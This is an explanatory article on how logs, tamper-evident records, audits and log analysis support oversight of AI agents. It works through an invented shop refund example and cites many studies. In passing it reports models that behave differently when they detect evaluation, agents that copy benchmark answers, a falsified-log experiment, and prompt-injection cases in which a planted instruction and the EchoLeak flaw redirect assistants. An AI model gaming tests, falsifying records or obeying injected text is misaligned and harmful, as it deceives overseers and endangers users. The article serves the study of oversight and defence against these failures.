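# Technical transparency for AI oversight: logs, interpretability and audit tools

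## What oversight of an AI system depends on seeing

In AI safety, technical transparency means the tools and records that let people find out what an AI system did, why it did it, and how far they can trust the evidence. These include logs of the system's activity, the reasoning that many current systems write out as they work, methods for reading a system's internal computation, and the tests that auditors run. Researchers and regulators care about them mainly because they support oversight, which means people noticing, understanding and correcting what an AI system does, and being able to answer for it.

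Oversight depends on being able to intervene as well as on seeing. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) separates "epistemic access", which is knowing enough about the system and the consequences of stepping in, from "causal power", which is the ability to change what the system does. Technical transparency can supply only epistemic access. A supervisor who has a stop button but doesn't know when to press it has only causal power. Knowing when to step in but being unable to is just as bad, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

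### The system and the traces it leaves

A model is the program at the core of an AI system. The models behind most current assistants take in text and produce text. Their output depends on their weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. When a message arrives, the model turns it into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer. The intermediate results are called activations. The model uses the same weights for every customer's message, but each message produces different activations, which are lost after the reply unless the operator saves them.

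An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. It consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results.

Suppose a shop runs two customer-service agents, and a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. Agent A opens the shop's refund policy, finds that damaged goods qualify within 30 days, looks up the order date, and refunds £40. Agent B refunds £40 without looking anything up, because messages like this one usually end in a refund. Both refunds are correct, the customer would be equally pleased with either, and they would look the same in the shop's accounts.

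The difference is visible only in the traces. A log is any record made while an AI system runs, including inputs, outputs, tool calls, tool results, and metadata such as times and model versions. A transcript is the ordered log of one run, from the agent's instructions to its last output. Agent A's transcript contains two look-ups before the payment, and Agent B's contains none. Either transcript may also contain a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before or between its actions and answers. The model writes this text as it writes everything else. It is not a printout of the model's internal computation, though people sometimes mistake it for one, and researchers have to test how well it matches the underlying activations.

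An audit is an examination of an AI system, or of a developer's claims about it, against stated criteria. The choice of criteria can change the result. In the kettle case, both agents pass if the auditor asks whether the agent issues correct refunds, but Agent B fails if the auditor asks whether it checks the policy before paying.

Access also limits what an auditor can establish. Black-box access lets the auditor send the agent messages and read its replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the chain of thought or the probabilities the model assigned to alternative words. White-box access includes all the weights and activations. An auditor who sees only replies and payments cannot tell the two agents apart in the kettle example, and has to think of a case in which they would behave differently.

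### Interpretability, explanation and documentation

People use "transparency" for several things, and one can be present without the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds in its glossary: algorithmic transparency is how far people can know the factors behind a system's output, and institutional transparency is what organisations publicly disclose. A finer division helps with oversight.

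Interpretability methods explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activations. A researcher studying the refund would look for signs that the order date or the 30-day rule affected the computation that led to the payment.

An explanation is an account, for a particular person, of why the system reached a result. If the shop's manager asks Agent B why it paid, the agent may well reply that the kettle was damaged and the order fell within the 30-day window. Both statements are true, but they are not the reasons Agent B paid.

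Documentation is what the developer or operator writes down about the system, such as its purpose, training data, test results and intended procedure. The shop's documentation may state that its agents consult the refund policy before every payment. Somebody needs to check that claim, and it would be false here because Agent B made a payment without consulting the policy.

Auditability is distinct from all of these. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as a system's capacity to undergo systematic, independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not the system is inherently transparent or explainable. An auditor with the transcripts and a written rule about look-ups can fail Agent B without understanding its weights. The paper still counts transparency and explainability as contributing to a good audit. That seems right, because the transcript shows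 the missing look-up but is little help in predicting whether the agent will skip it again.

### Three kinds of evidence

An overseer can draw on behaviour in tests, on records of real use, and on internal computation.

The great advantage of a test is that the tester chooses the case and knows the right answer. To distinguish the two agents, a tester can invent a customer whose kettle arrived broken 45 days ago. Presumably Agent A will refuse the refund and Agent B will pay it. The tester can repeat this a hundred times with varied wording and count the refunds. But the test only works if somebody thinks of the 45-day case and scores the right thing. Both agents would pass a test that scores only the final refund on ordinary cases.

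This problem has appeared in tests of AI agents. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models as agents in simulated airline and retail customer service, and found that 27–78% of the successes the benchmark reported concealed violations, such as breaking a policy or telling the customer something untrue. GPT-5, one of the three models, also judged the results, so the range reflects its errors and any leniency towards its own work. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) avoided relying on a model as judge by building the checks into the simulation, where agents had to obtain medical care for patients. Of 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke a procedural rule. In 126 of those, the agent took an action or sent a message without the evidence to support it, as Agent B did. In this setting, a guess can send a patient's records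 to the wrong clinic.

Tests have a second weakness, which better scoring does not fix. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real deployment and change their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a news-agency item on the report's release. If Agent B looks up the policy only when a message reads like a test, the tester will certify it even though it answers the shop's customers without looking up the policy.

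Records of real use avoid this problem, because they come from the deployment itself. They also include situations that no tester would have imagined. But nobody has marked the recorded refunds as right or wrong, and the overseer cannot go back and change one detail of a real customer's case to see whether the decision would have changed. A transcript can establish that the policy text reached the model, but not whether the text affected the decision. Suppose Agent A opened the policy but then paid for the same reason as Agent B, because such messages usually end in a refund. Its transcript would still contain both look-ups in the right order.

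Examining the model's internal computation can help answer that question. With white-box access, a researcher can look for the parts of the activations that carry the 30-day rule, alter them, and see whether the refund changes. If it doesn't, the model probably looked up the rule without using it. In principle, this kind of evidence could also reveal a disposition that no test or customer has yet triggered. But the claim that a pattern of activations carries the 30-day rule is a hypothesis that needs its own testing. Examining the model also can't establish that the kettle was really broken, that the money left the account, or that 30 days was the shop's actual policy. The overseer has to get those facts from logs and from the world outside the model.

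### From a failure to its correction

Now suppose Agent B guesses wrong and refunds £400 on an order that did not qualify. Errors of this kind do occur, at least on benchmarks: Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. For oversight to correct the failure, the system has to record it, something has to bring it to a person's attention, that person has to understand it correctly, and somebody has to act in time. Each step presupposes the one before, so the chance of getting to the end is a product of conditional probabilities:

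P(correction) = P(recording) × P(surfacing | recording) × P(understanding | surfacing) × P(timely action | understanding)

The vertical bar means "given". P(surfacing | recording) is the share of recorded failures that come to somebody's attention, so it excludes failures the system never recorded.

Gaube and colleagues set out the preconditions for successful oversight that these steps follow, but they did not propose the multiplication. They say monitoring requires available information and people who detect the relevant cues and interpret them correctly. Intervention then requires people with the authority and skill to act, and a feasible action.

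All the numbers in the table below are invented. They serve only to show how the chain behaves.

| Case | Recording | Surfacing | Understanding | Timely action | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 22% |
| Perfect recording | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 24% |
| Better surfacing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 39% |
| Every link at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 66% |

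At the starting point, nearly four in five failures go uncorrected, even though no single link looks disastrous. Perfect recording barely helps because recording was already the strongest link. Raising surfacing from 0.5 to 0.9 helps far more. Perfecting a link multiplies the share of failures corrected by one divided by that link's current value, so the weakest link offers the most room for improvement. In the last row, each of the four links works 90% of the time, yet about a third of failures still go uncorrected. To correct 90% of failures, each link would have to work about 97% of the time.

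Recording still matters, because the chain can't do better than its worst link. An organization that records a fifth of its agents' failures will correct at most a fifth of them this way, however good its reviewers are. A value of 0.9 for the first link may also be too high. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that in most deployed agent systems, nobody can confidently establish what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

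The links also interact. Recording ten times as much may make each failure easier to understand and harder to find. And there are routes around the chain altogether: an overcharged customer will complain, log or no log. (The customer who got £400 by mistake probably won't.)

*The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack, built from known ones, in which logs capture an AI assistant's whole chain of reasoning but do not prevent a loss. The assistant, used at a financial firm, summarises a news item in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to recommend an urgent wire transfer. It then drafts an email recommending the transfer to a client. A busy manager, who has had four months of good drafts, sends the email with light edits, and the money is gone before the compliance team's daily review.

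Kumar and Jha conclude that legibility on its own yields "data, not oversight". In their view, the firm lacked a rule, checkable by software, that text from news sources may inform a summary but may not produce recommendations to the client. This matters for surfacing because neither a program nor a reviewer can search a log for failures until somebody has defined what counts as one. The shop has to write down "no refund without a policy look-up" before Agent B's failure to mention a look-up counts as a finding.

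The scenario also shows that "in time" depends on what the overseer hopes to achieve. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which stops or overrides a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which uses patterns across many cases to redesign or retrain the system. The daily review came too late to save the client's money but early enough to change the assistant before the next attack. With the same log, the figure for the last link can therefore be respectable under systemic oversight and near zero under real-time oversight.

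### When a review finds nothing

Most reviews of AI systems find no failure. Such a result is reassuring only to the extent that the review would have detected a failure if there had been one.

Suppose that one month in ten contains a bad refund like the £400 one, and that reviewers never raise a false alarm. Finding a failure takes only the first three links, so at the table's invented starting values, reviewers would recognise a bad refund with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 27%. If they report nothing for a month, the probability that the month's accounts contain a bad refund falls from 10% to (0.1 × 0.73) / (0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9), or about 7.5%. The same report from reviewers who would have caught 95% of such refunds would lower it to about 0.6%.

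So "we found no failures" is close to worthless without an estimate of what the search would have caught. *EIO-Agents* (2026) criticizes agent evaluation in general for the same reason. A company can decide whether to deploy an agent because of a dashboard score of 92, even though the dashboard doesn't show what that score is based on.

Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts when an auditor checks a rule against a log: the system complied, the system violated the rule, or the question is undecidable from the log. If the shop logs payments but not look-ups, then whether the agent opened the policy first is undecidable for every refund. A careless search for violations will find none for either Agent A or Agent B, and somebody may report that both complied. Logging look-ups mostly fixes this, but a missing entry can still mean either that the agent skipped the look-up or that the logger failed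 to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase of a run as a possible remedy, but regard the problem as open.

The shop can directly measure how much a review catches by planting errors in the records. It could slip 50 bad refunds into a month's records without telling the reviewers, then count how many they flag. If they flag 14, the shop can consider that 28% catch rate when it reads their next clean report. The rate applies only to the kinds of failure somebody thought to plant, and other kinds may well be harder to spot.

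## Logging: what has to be recorded, kept intact and retained

A reviewer can find a bad refund in the records only if the software recorded the relevant facts while the agent ran. The operator then has to keep those records unchanged until someone reviews them, which may be months later. Operators make most of the decisions about what to log and how to keep it before anything goes wrong, because nobody can add a missing field to an old log.

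### One run, field by field

In a slightly more realistic version of the shop, a front-desk agent talks to customers and passes refunds to a sub-agent, an agent that works on another agent's instructions. The shop's rules require a manager to approve any refund over £100. One morning the sub-agent refunds £400 on an order that did not qualify, without a manager's approval.

Some of what the log must record is set before the run: the model's instructions, exact version and settings, and which safeguards (filters and approval steps) were on. These rarely change during a run, so the logger can store them once and refer to them by version number. Safeguards need their own entry because staff can switch them off, sometimes for a good reason and with permission. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) defines an audit trail as a ledger that links technical events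 to approvals and waivers, so that an organisation can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it.

During the run, the log must record everything that enters and leaves the model. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend the same for each component of the scaffold around it, because an agent may fail to fix a bug when the scaffold never passed on the full error message. If only the model were logged, that failure would look like carelessness.

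A log needs more than one line for each action. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources and environment behind it, the versions of the code, and the agent that delegated the task. Recording both the proposed action and the executed one helps investigators locate faults. For example, if the model asked to refund £40 and a bug in the scaffold sent £400, they would need both entries to trace the error to the scaffold.

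Researchers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning text. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out because it varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Ezell and colleagues list it among the few items relevant to every kind of cause they look for. An operator whose contract allows logging can address some of the privacy concern by storing the reasoning separately, letting fewer people read it and deleting it sooner.

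Finally, the log needs any human intervention, and the work of the grader if there is one. A grader is a person or program that scores a run, and the log should hold both what the grader read and what it decided. A compact record of the £400 payment could look like this:

```
run         r-8841, step 3
time        2026-03-14 10:02:15 UTC
agent       refund-agent 2.4
parent      service-agent 3.1, run r-8840, step 6
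model       model-x, version 2026-02-11
config      instructions v12, temperature 0.2
safeguards  fraud filter: on; manager approval: off
reasoning   "Kettle arrived broken. These usually get a refund."
call        pay_refund(order 55107, £400.00)
result      accepted, payment p-20931
permission  grant g-5531: refunds up to £500, until 18:00
human       none
grader      read: final reply to customer; verdict: pass
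```

(The grader's line would really be a separate, later entry.) Remove any one field and a question becomes unanswerable:

| Missing field | Question nobody can answer from this record |
|---|---|
| Time | Did the agent pay before or after somebody switched approvals off? |
| Agent and parent | Which agent made the payment, and at whose request? |
| Model version | Which model should an investigator use to re-run the case? |
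| Configuration | Did the instructions tell the agent to check the policy? |
| Safeguards | Did the approval step fail, or was it off? |
| Reasoning | Did the model write anything about the policy before paying? |
| Call | How much did the agent try to pay, and on which order? |
| Result | Did the payment go through? |
| Permission | Did the agent have authority to pay £400? |
| Human | Did anybody see the payment and let it pass? |
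| Grader's input | Did the grader overlook the £400, or never receive it? |
| Grader's verdict | Did the shop's own check raise an alarm? |

"Human: none" and a blank are different log entries, since a blank may only mean that the logger failed. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example. A firm's policy requires a person to approve each email with an attachment before an agent sends it outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains no approval, and the approval server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. Zhao concludes that whether the agent followed the policy is undecidable, and counts the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

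### What incident investigators need besides the log

The sample record is enough to reconstruct what happened, but often not why it happened. Ezell and colleagues draw on aviation accident investigation to divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors include training data, instructions and scaffolding. Contextual factors include an unclear task, a broken tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or execute that can be observed in the agent's behaviour. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that the agent has a humanlike mind.

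Investigators can't separate these using activity logs alone. They also need information about the tools, and system documentation with a change log covering each model version and each change to the scaffold. The state of a tool before and after the agent used it is particularly easy to lose. If an agent's log consists of browser snapshots, for example, investigators may not be able to tell whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. To re-run an incident, they need the same model version and settings and, in severe cases, access to the scaffold's code or the model's internals.

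Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as a case study. This flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it, and public advisories describe what happened, but an outsider still can't tell whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or distinguished them and followed the hidden instructions anyway. The two failures would need different repairs. Ezell and colleagues say that finding out which one occurred would require the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text, and the change log for the defences.

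They want only some of this published. Incident reports would include redacted logs, version numbers and basic facts about the tools, while developers and deployers would keep the complete records and release them to investigators on request. This works only if the records still exist when investigators ask for them and if companies co-operate, and without regulation their co-operation is voluntary.

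### When a record can support a finding

A log can be long and detailed but still useless for a particular question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) examines when a record is enough to settle a yes-or-no question about specific events. A record is enough if some procedure that uses only that record always returns the true answer. If two histories with different answers would leave the same record, no such procedure exists, and no auditor, however skilled, can settle the question from the record alone.

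Under Janssen's evidentiary-adequacy criterion, a record must contain two things to be usable for answering such a question. The first is typing, which maps events to the categories in the rule, for example by marking a file as protected data or an address as outside the company. The second is the relation on which the answer depends, such as which input an output came from or whether a permission was still valid when it was used.

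His best example involves two agents at one company. Agent A is allowed to read a "deal room" of confidential information about a pending deal, and Agent B is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. Both do so, and the log marks both actions as allowed. The company breached its information barrier only if something Agent A read reached the desk through Agent B, but a log that lists only the read and the send would be identical whether or not that happened. To show whether there was a breach, the record has to link the read to the send and label the deal room and the trading desk as being on opposite sides of the barrier.

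A list of executed actions also doesn't show whether a person could have intervened, because it leaves out whether somebody with authority was reachable and how many seconds they had to act.

Janssen's argument establishes less than its formality suggests. He assumes a bare log that holds only the action, the time and whether the system permitted it, so his conclusion that the log lacks other information follows directly from that assumption. A log with the full text of what Agent A read and what Agent B sent might show the same paragraph in both, without any label or link. The criterion allows for this by accepting "functionally equivalent" forms, which makes it harder to refute but less informative. Janssen raises the objection that the criterion is trivial and has designed, but not yet run, an experiment to test it. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions, one using a bare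 log, one a log with provenance links, and one a log with both links and legal labels. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial.

He also states three other limits. The criterion is a necessary condition, so a record can satisfy it and still be incomplete or false. It doesn't apply to fairness, robustness or any other property of many cases taken together. And it can't help where information travels by a route nobody instruments, such as the model's internal state or an employee who reads one screen and types into another.

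A little evidence suggests that typed fields help in practice. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and searched for them. A text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a query on a typed field returned only the relevant entry. A text search for "delegation" returned all 13 delegations when only one mattered. The researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, and compared their system with plain text search, so its advantage over a good commercial tool would probably be smaller.

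### Identifiers and shared formats

In the deal-room example, the log must reliably show who did what. An agent identifier is a label that lets people attribute actions in different records to the same agent. In practice one label isn't enough, because the log has to distinguish the software and its version, the particular run, and the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The log also needs a correlation identifier, a reference number that appears both there and in the records of the system that carried out the action.

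An identifier finer than the account name would prevent a failure in Zhao's email case. The mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, lists four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists three. Human staff also use the account. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route nobody logs, the email's log entry may have gone missing, or a member of staff may have written it. Without the finer identifier, the auditor can't tell which of these happened.

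An identifier that an agent writes into its own log is also only an assertion, since any other program could write the same string. A stronger method is for a separate server to issue a signed permission, called a grant, to a particular agent for a particular purpose. Zhao describes a September 2026 draft that takes this approach, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Under the draft, a click on "confirm" in the agent's own interface does not by itself count as authorisation. In Zhao's case, one email has such a click but no grant. If the server's log of grants is complete, that email contradicts the firm's claim that it followed its policy. When one agent delegates to another, Bindschaedler and colleagues want the second agent's record to point to the exact entry in the first agent's log and state the scope of the authority. For delegation between organisations,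 they would add a signed token.

According to Zhao, the draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. A shop that logged only those fields could tell from its log that its agent had called the refund tool, but not that the amount was £400.

Shared formats are meant to let different tools read the same log. The main effort for live systems is OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software reports on its own operation. It represents a run as spans, which are timed records of operations such as calling a model or executing a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define names for an agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that responded. Only the type of operation and the provider are always required. Many other fields are required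 when available, but the system instructions and chat history are "opt-in", so an operator can follow the conventions without recording what the customer asked.

That default is reasonable because message content is bulky and full of personal data. But readers shouldn't assume a log contains what they need just because it conforms to the format.

OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in each of five successive versions, including an event for evaluations and new names for tool calls. An earlier design with one event per message was hard to query in long conversations. The conventions now have their own repository, but Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that it had no official release as of 21 August 2026. Operators who adopt the conventions need to record which version they used.

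Many researchers test AI models with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Its logs record the task and model configuration, the messages and tool calls for each test case, and the score, often with the grader's explanation. A reviewer can compare the grader's decision with the transcript.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Anyone who can edit a log file can change a recorded £400 to £40. A tamper-evident log makes such a change detectable, though it doesn't prevent it. The methods are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them from Haber and Stornetta's linked time-stamps to Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

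They use a hash function, H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. The common function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing a single character of the input gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the one before:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record, || means "joined end to end", and h_0 is a fixed starting value. If someone edits record 3, h_3 and every later hash no longer match. Deleting or swapping records in the middle has the same effect.

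Someone who edits record 3 can hide the change by recalculating every hash from there to the end, which leaves a consistent chain. To catch this, somebody outside the operator's control must hold a copy of a hash from before the edit. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, exposes its latest hash so that operators can store it in external storage that allows additions but no changes.

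A chain is also clumsy to check, because proving that record 3 belongs to a chain of a million records requires the operator to supply everything that came after it. A Merkle tree fixes this. The logger hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, is left. It signs the root with a private key, and anybody with the matching public key can verify the signature. Auditors must get that key from somewhere other than the log, as Beshane (2026) points out in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, because a forger could supply a false key along with a false signature.

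To prove that record 3 is in a tree of eight records, the operator gives the auditor record 3 and three hashes: the hash of record 4, the joint hash of records 1 and 2, and the joint hash of records 5 to 8. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with the three hashes one at a time, in that order, and compares the outcome with the signed root. If they match, record 3 was in the tree when the logger signed the root. This is called an inclusion proof, and it reveals nothing readable about the other seven records.

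Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so a proof for n records needs about log₂ n of them. For about a million records (2²⁰), that is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds one hash. Proofs in working systems carry some extra data. *Right to History* (2026) cites 3 KB for 80 million events, where the hashes alone would take 27 × 32 = 864 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor kept the signed root from when the log had four records, and it now has eight. The operator supplies the joint hash of records 5 to 8. If the old root combined with that hash gives the new root, the first four records are still there, unchanged and in order. (Less tidy numbers take a few more hashes.)

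One trick remains. The operator can keep two versions of the log and show each to a different auditor. Both versions are internally valid, so the auditors will notice only if they compare roots, or if the operator must publish them. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers on a simulated log of 10,000 events, tampering at ten positions for each kind of attack:

| Attack detected | Plain log | Hash chain | Plus Merkle tree | Plus published roots |
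|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last record, because there was no later record to check it against. An intruder likewise has the best chance of tampering undetected at the end of the log, among entries whose root the operator hasn't yet published. If the system logs one event a second and the operator publishes a root for every 100 events, at most 100 seconds of entries are vulnerable.

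Their system publishes its roots on a blockchain, at a projected cost per 100,000 events of $2.30 on a cheap network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. This seems unnecessary for most purposes. They say that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audit, and that a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler when both parties already trust it. But it does matter that the witness is independent, because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes, an append-only log within the operator's own domain can reveal tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

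### False entries and missing entries

These measures protect a record once it enters the log. They can't prove that the entry was accurate when the logger wrote it, or that the logger recorded everything.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that a hash chain can verify even when the log was false as written. They gave a coding agent's scaffold a hash chain over its own log, then made the scaffold falsify the log. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28.

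Zhao proves the general point about omissions. If every action had approval in one history, and in another the agent also took an unapproved action without logging it, the agent's log is identical in both. Any rule that relies only on this log must give the same result for both, so it can never soundly conclude that every action had approval. Signatures don't change this, because an omitted action has no log entry to sign. Disproving the claim is much easier, since it takes only one verified unapproved action.

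A record can also be false without anyone intending to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, as released. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records looked complete but lacked tool calls the model had made.

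The remedy is a second record that the logged system can't write to. Dai and colleagues placed one at the two points a scaffold can't avoid. One part logged every message between the scaffold and the model, and the other logged every process start and file change. They then compared this ledger with the scaffold's own log. Events that appeared only in the ledger had been omitted from the log, and entries that appeared only in the log had been fabricated or rewritten.

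In 84 runs with GPT-5.5, using comparison rules fixed beforehand, the method found 64 of 66 planted alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, though it did flag SWE-agent's genuine omissions. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers added exceptions after seeing the data. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the false-alarm rate over a day's work is unknown.

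The ledger needed both halves. In another experiment, the researchers changed a failing test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the log, so the model-side ledger recorded the false pass. The environment-side ledger had the test process's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide.

The design also physically separates the agent from its log. An agent with a command line on the machine that stores its log may be able to edit the file or reach the model by a route that bypasses the logger. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the only route to the network went through the logging program, and the scaffold had no write access to the ledger. The operator controls both the scaffold and the ledger and could still alter the log, but it can be checked against the model provider's records. In these runs, the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls matched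 the ledger byte for byte.

Records that an outsider can check without trusting the agent framework that produced them are rare in deployed software, and possibly absent. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks and found none that kept one. Two language models made that assessment, and no human checked their work on this property, so it deserves some caution. Operators can get a second record without waiting for the frameworks to change. The shop's bank already records every payment, and the shop can reconcile that list with the agent's log each night. For policy look-ups, it can use the access log of the server that stores the policy.

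Entries can also be lost if the agent pays before the logger writes, because a crash in between leaves a payment with no record. Beshane measured how much writing the record first slows a system down. On one computer, a system that returned its decision before the record was safely on disk handled about 27,000 requests a second, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. Waiting for the disk each time cut that to about 240 requests a second and raised the delay to 16 milliseconds. That delay is negligible for a refund agent that spends seconds on each reply, so the shop should make the logger write first. A system that checks thousands of requests a second may have to wait for the disk only before actions it can't undo.

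### How long to keep logs, and who may read them

A complete log of the shop's agents contains customers' names, addresses, purchases and complaints. The detail that makes it useful to an investigator also makes a leak more damaging. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an incident needs investigation or when agents do work where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions.

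Their example of current practice, from May 2025, is Anthropic, which kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. With a short default, someone has to notice a failure before the log is deleted. If an annual audit finds the customer with the £400 refund, a 30-day log will have been deleted long before.

OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which the provider stores nothing unless the law requires it. Businesses that handle medical or legal records have good reason to want this. But it removes the provider's copy of the model calls, which in the work of Dai and colleagues was the one record the operator couldn't alter. The customer then holds the only log and may also be the party under investigation. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible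 in such cases, and suggest strict eligibility rules to at least reduce misuse. Having an independent custodian hold encrypted logs or signed roots would also help, though it would be less convenient.

Removing a whole record breaks the chain that reveals tampering, but a system can delete a record's content and keep its hash. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the content of each record and calculates the chain over hashes and decisions. When the retention period ends, it clears the encrypted content and leaves the rest. Auditors can still verify that a decision took place and what its outcome was, but nobody can recover the customer's message.

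Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. But the system derives those keys from a master key for each batch, so anybody who obtains the batch key can read everything in the batch. Deleting a single event's key doesn't erase the event, because the operator can derive the key again. The researchers say that whether erasure by deleting keys satisfies European data-protection law depends on jurisdiction and on what the remaining metadata reveals. Hashes can also reveal the data they stand for. A hash of a long message is safe in practice, but a refund amount has so few possible values that somebody could hash them all and look for a match. Beshane also warns about fields with few possible values.

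Storing logs costs less than people tend to assume, if the operator avoids saving the same text repeatedly. Integrity data adds little. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, an event took 512 bytes with it, against 272 in a plain log. Repeated text takes far more space, because an agent's model normally receives the entire conversation again at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 words, a logger that saves every input in full stores (1 + 2 + … + 100) × 1,000, or about 5 million words, for a run with 100,000 words of content. Storing each message once and referring back to it cuts this about fifty-fold.

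Operators also save money by sampling, which means keeping only a share of runs. This works well for estimating how common a failure is, but the particular run someone needs to explain may be missing. If the shop keeps a random 10% of runs, it has a one-in-ten chance of still having the record of the £400 refund. Even with ten such refunds in a month, the chance of having kept at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Operators can choose better after a run, when they know how it ended. OpenTelemetry lists attributes that should be available for sampling decisions at the start of a span, such as the operation, the provider and the model, but an operator can't tell from any of them that the agent is about to overpay a customer. The shop could keep everything for a few weeks, then keep only the runs that involved a large refund or a complaint, plus a random sample of the others for comparison.

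Privacy-preserving summaries can partly replace reading logs. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, uses a model to extract features such as the topic from each conversation, groups similar conversations, and has a model describe each group without including identifying details. It discards groups that are too small. Urania, which Google researchers published in 2025, adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published result. Such summaries let a provider notice that thousands of people are using its model for something new, while few employees need to see a customer's words. They are poorly suited to investigating incidents because they protect privacy by hiding whatever is rare. A single £400 refund would not appear in the summary, and the shop would still need the transcript to find out why the agent paid it.

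## Log analysis: turning transcripts into findings

The transcript of the £400 refund helps only if somebody finds and reads it. A shop whose agents handle a million conversations can't read them all, so it needs a way to choose which ones to read, decide what counts as a failure, and estimate how many failures it missed. This is log analysis, which means systematically searching and interpreting logs to establish how a system behaved. Most published methods come from people who test agents, but the methods largely apply to records of real use too.

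### What a pass-or-fail score hides

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Agent benchmarks usually report only the share of tasks passed, and people infer from this score that an agent is capable, useful and safe. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agent logs, checked the problems they found against reports from testing organisations, and sorted them by which of these inferences each one undermines.

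| What people infer from the score | What can go wrong | Example from logs |
|---|---|---|
| A high score means the agent has the skill | The agent gets the answer without doing the task | Web agents found the benchmark's own answers online and copied them |
| A low score means it lacks the skill | The software or the grader gets in the way | A scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on the HCAST benchmark by 16% |
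| The skill carries over to real work | The benchmark ignores something users need | Maintainers would have rejected half of the passing software fixes on SWE-Bench |
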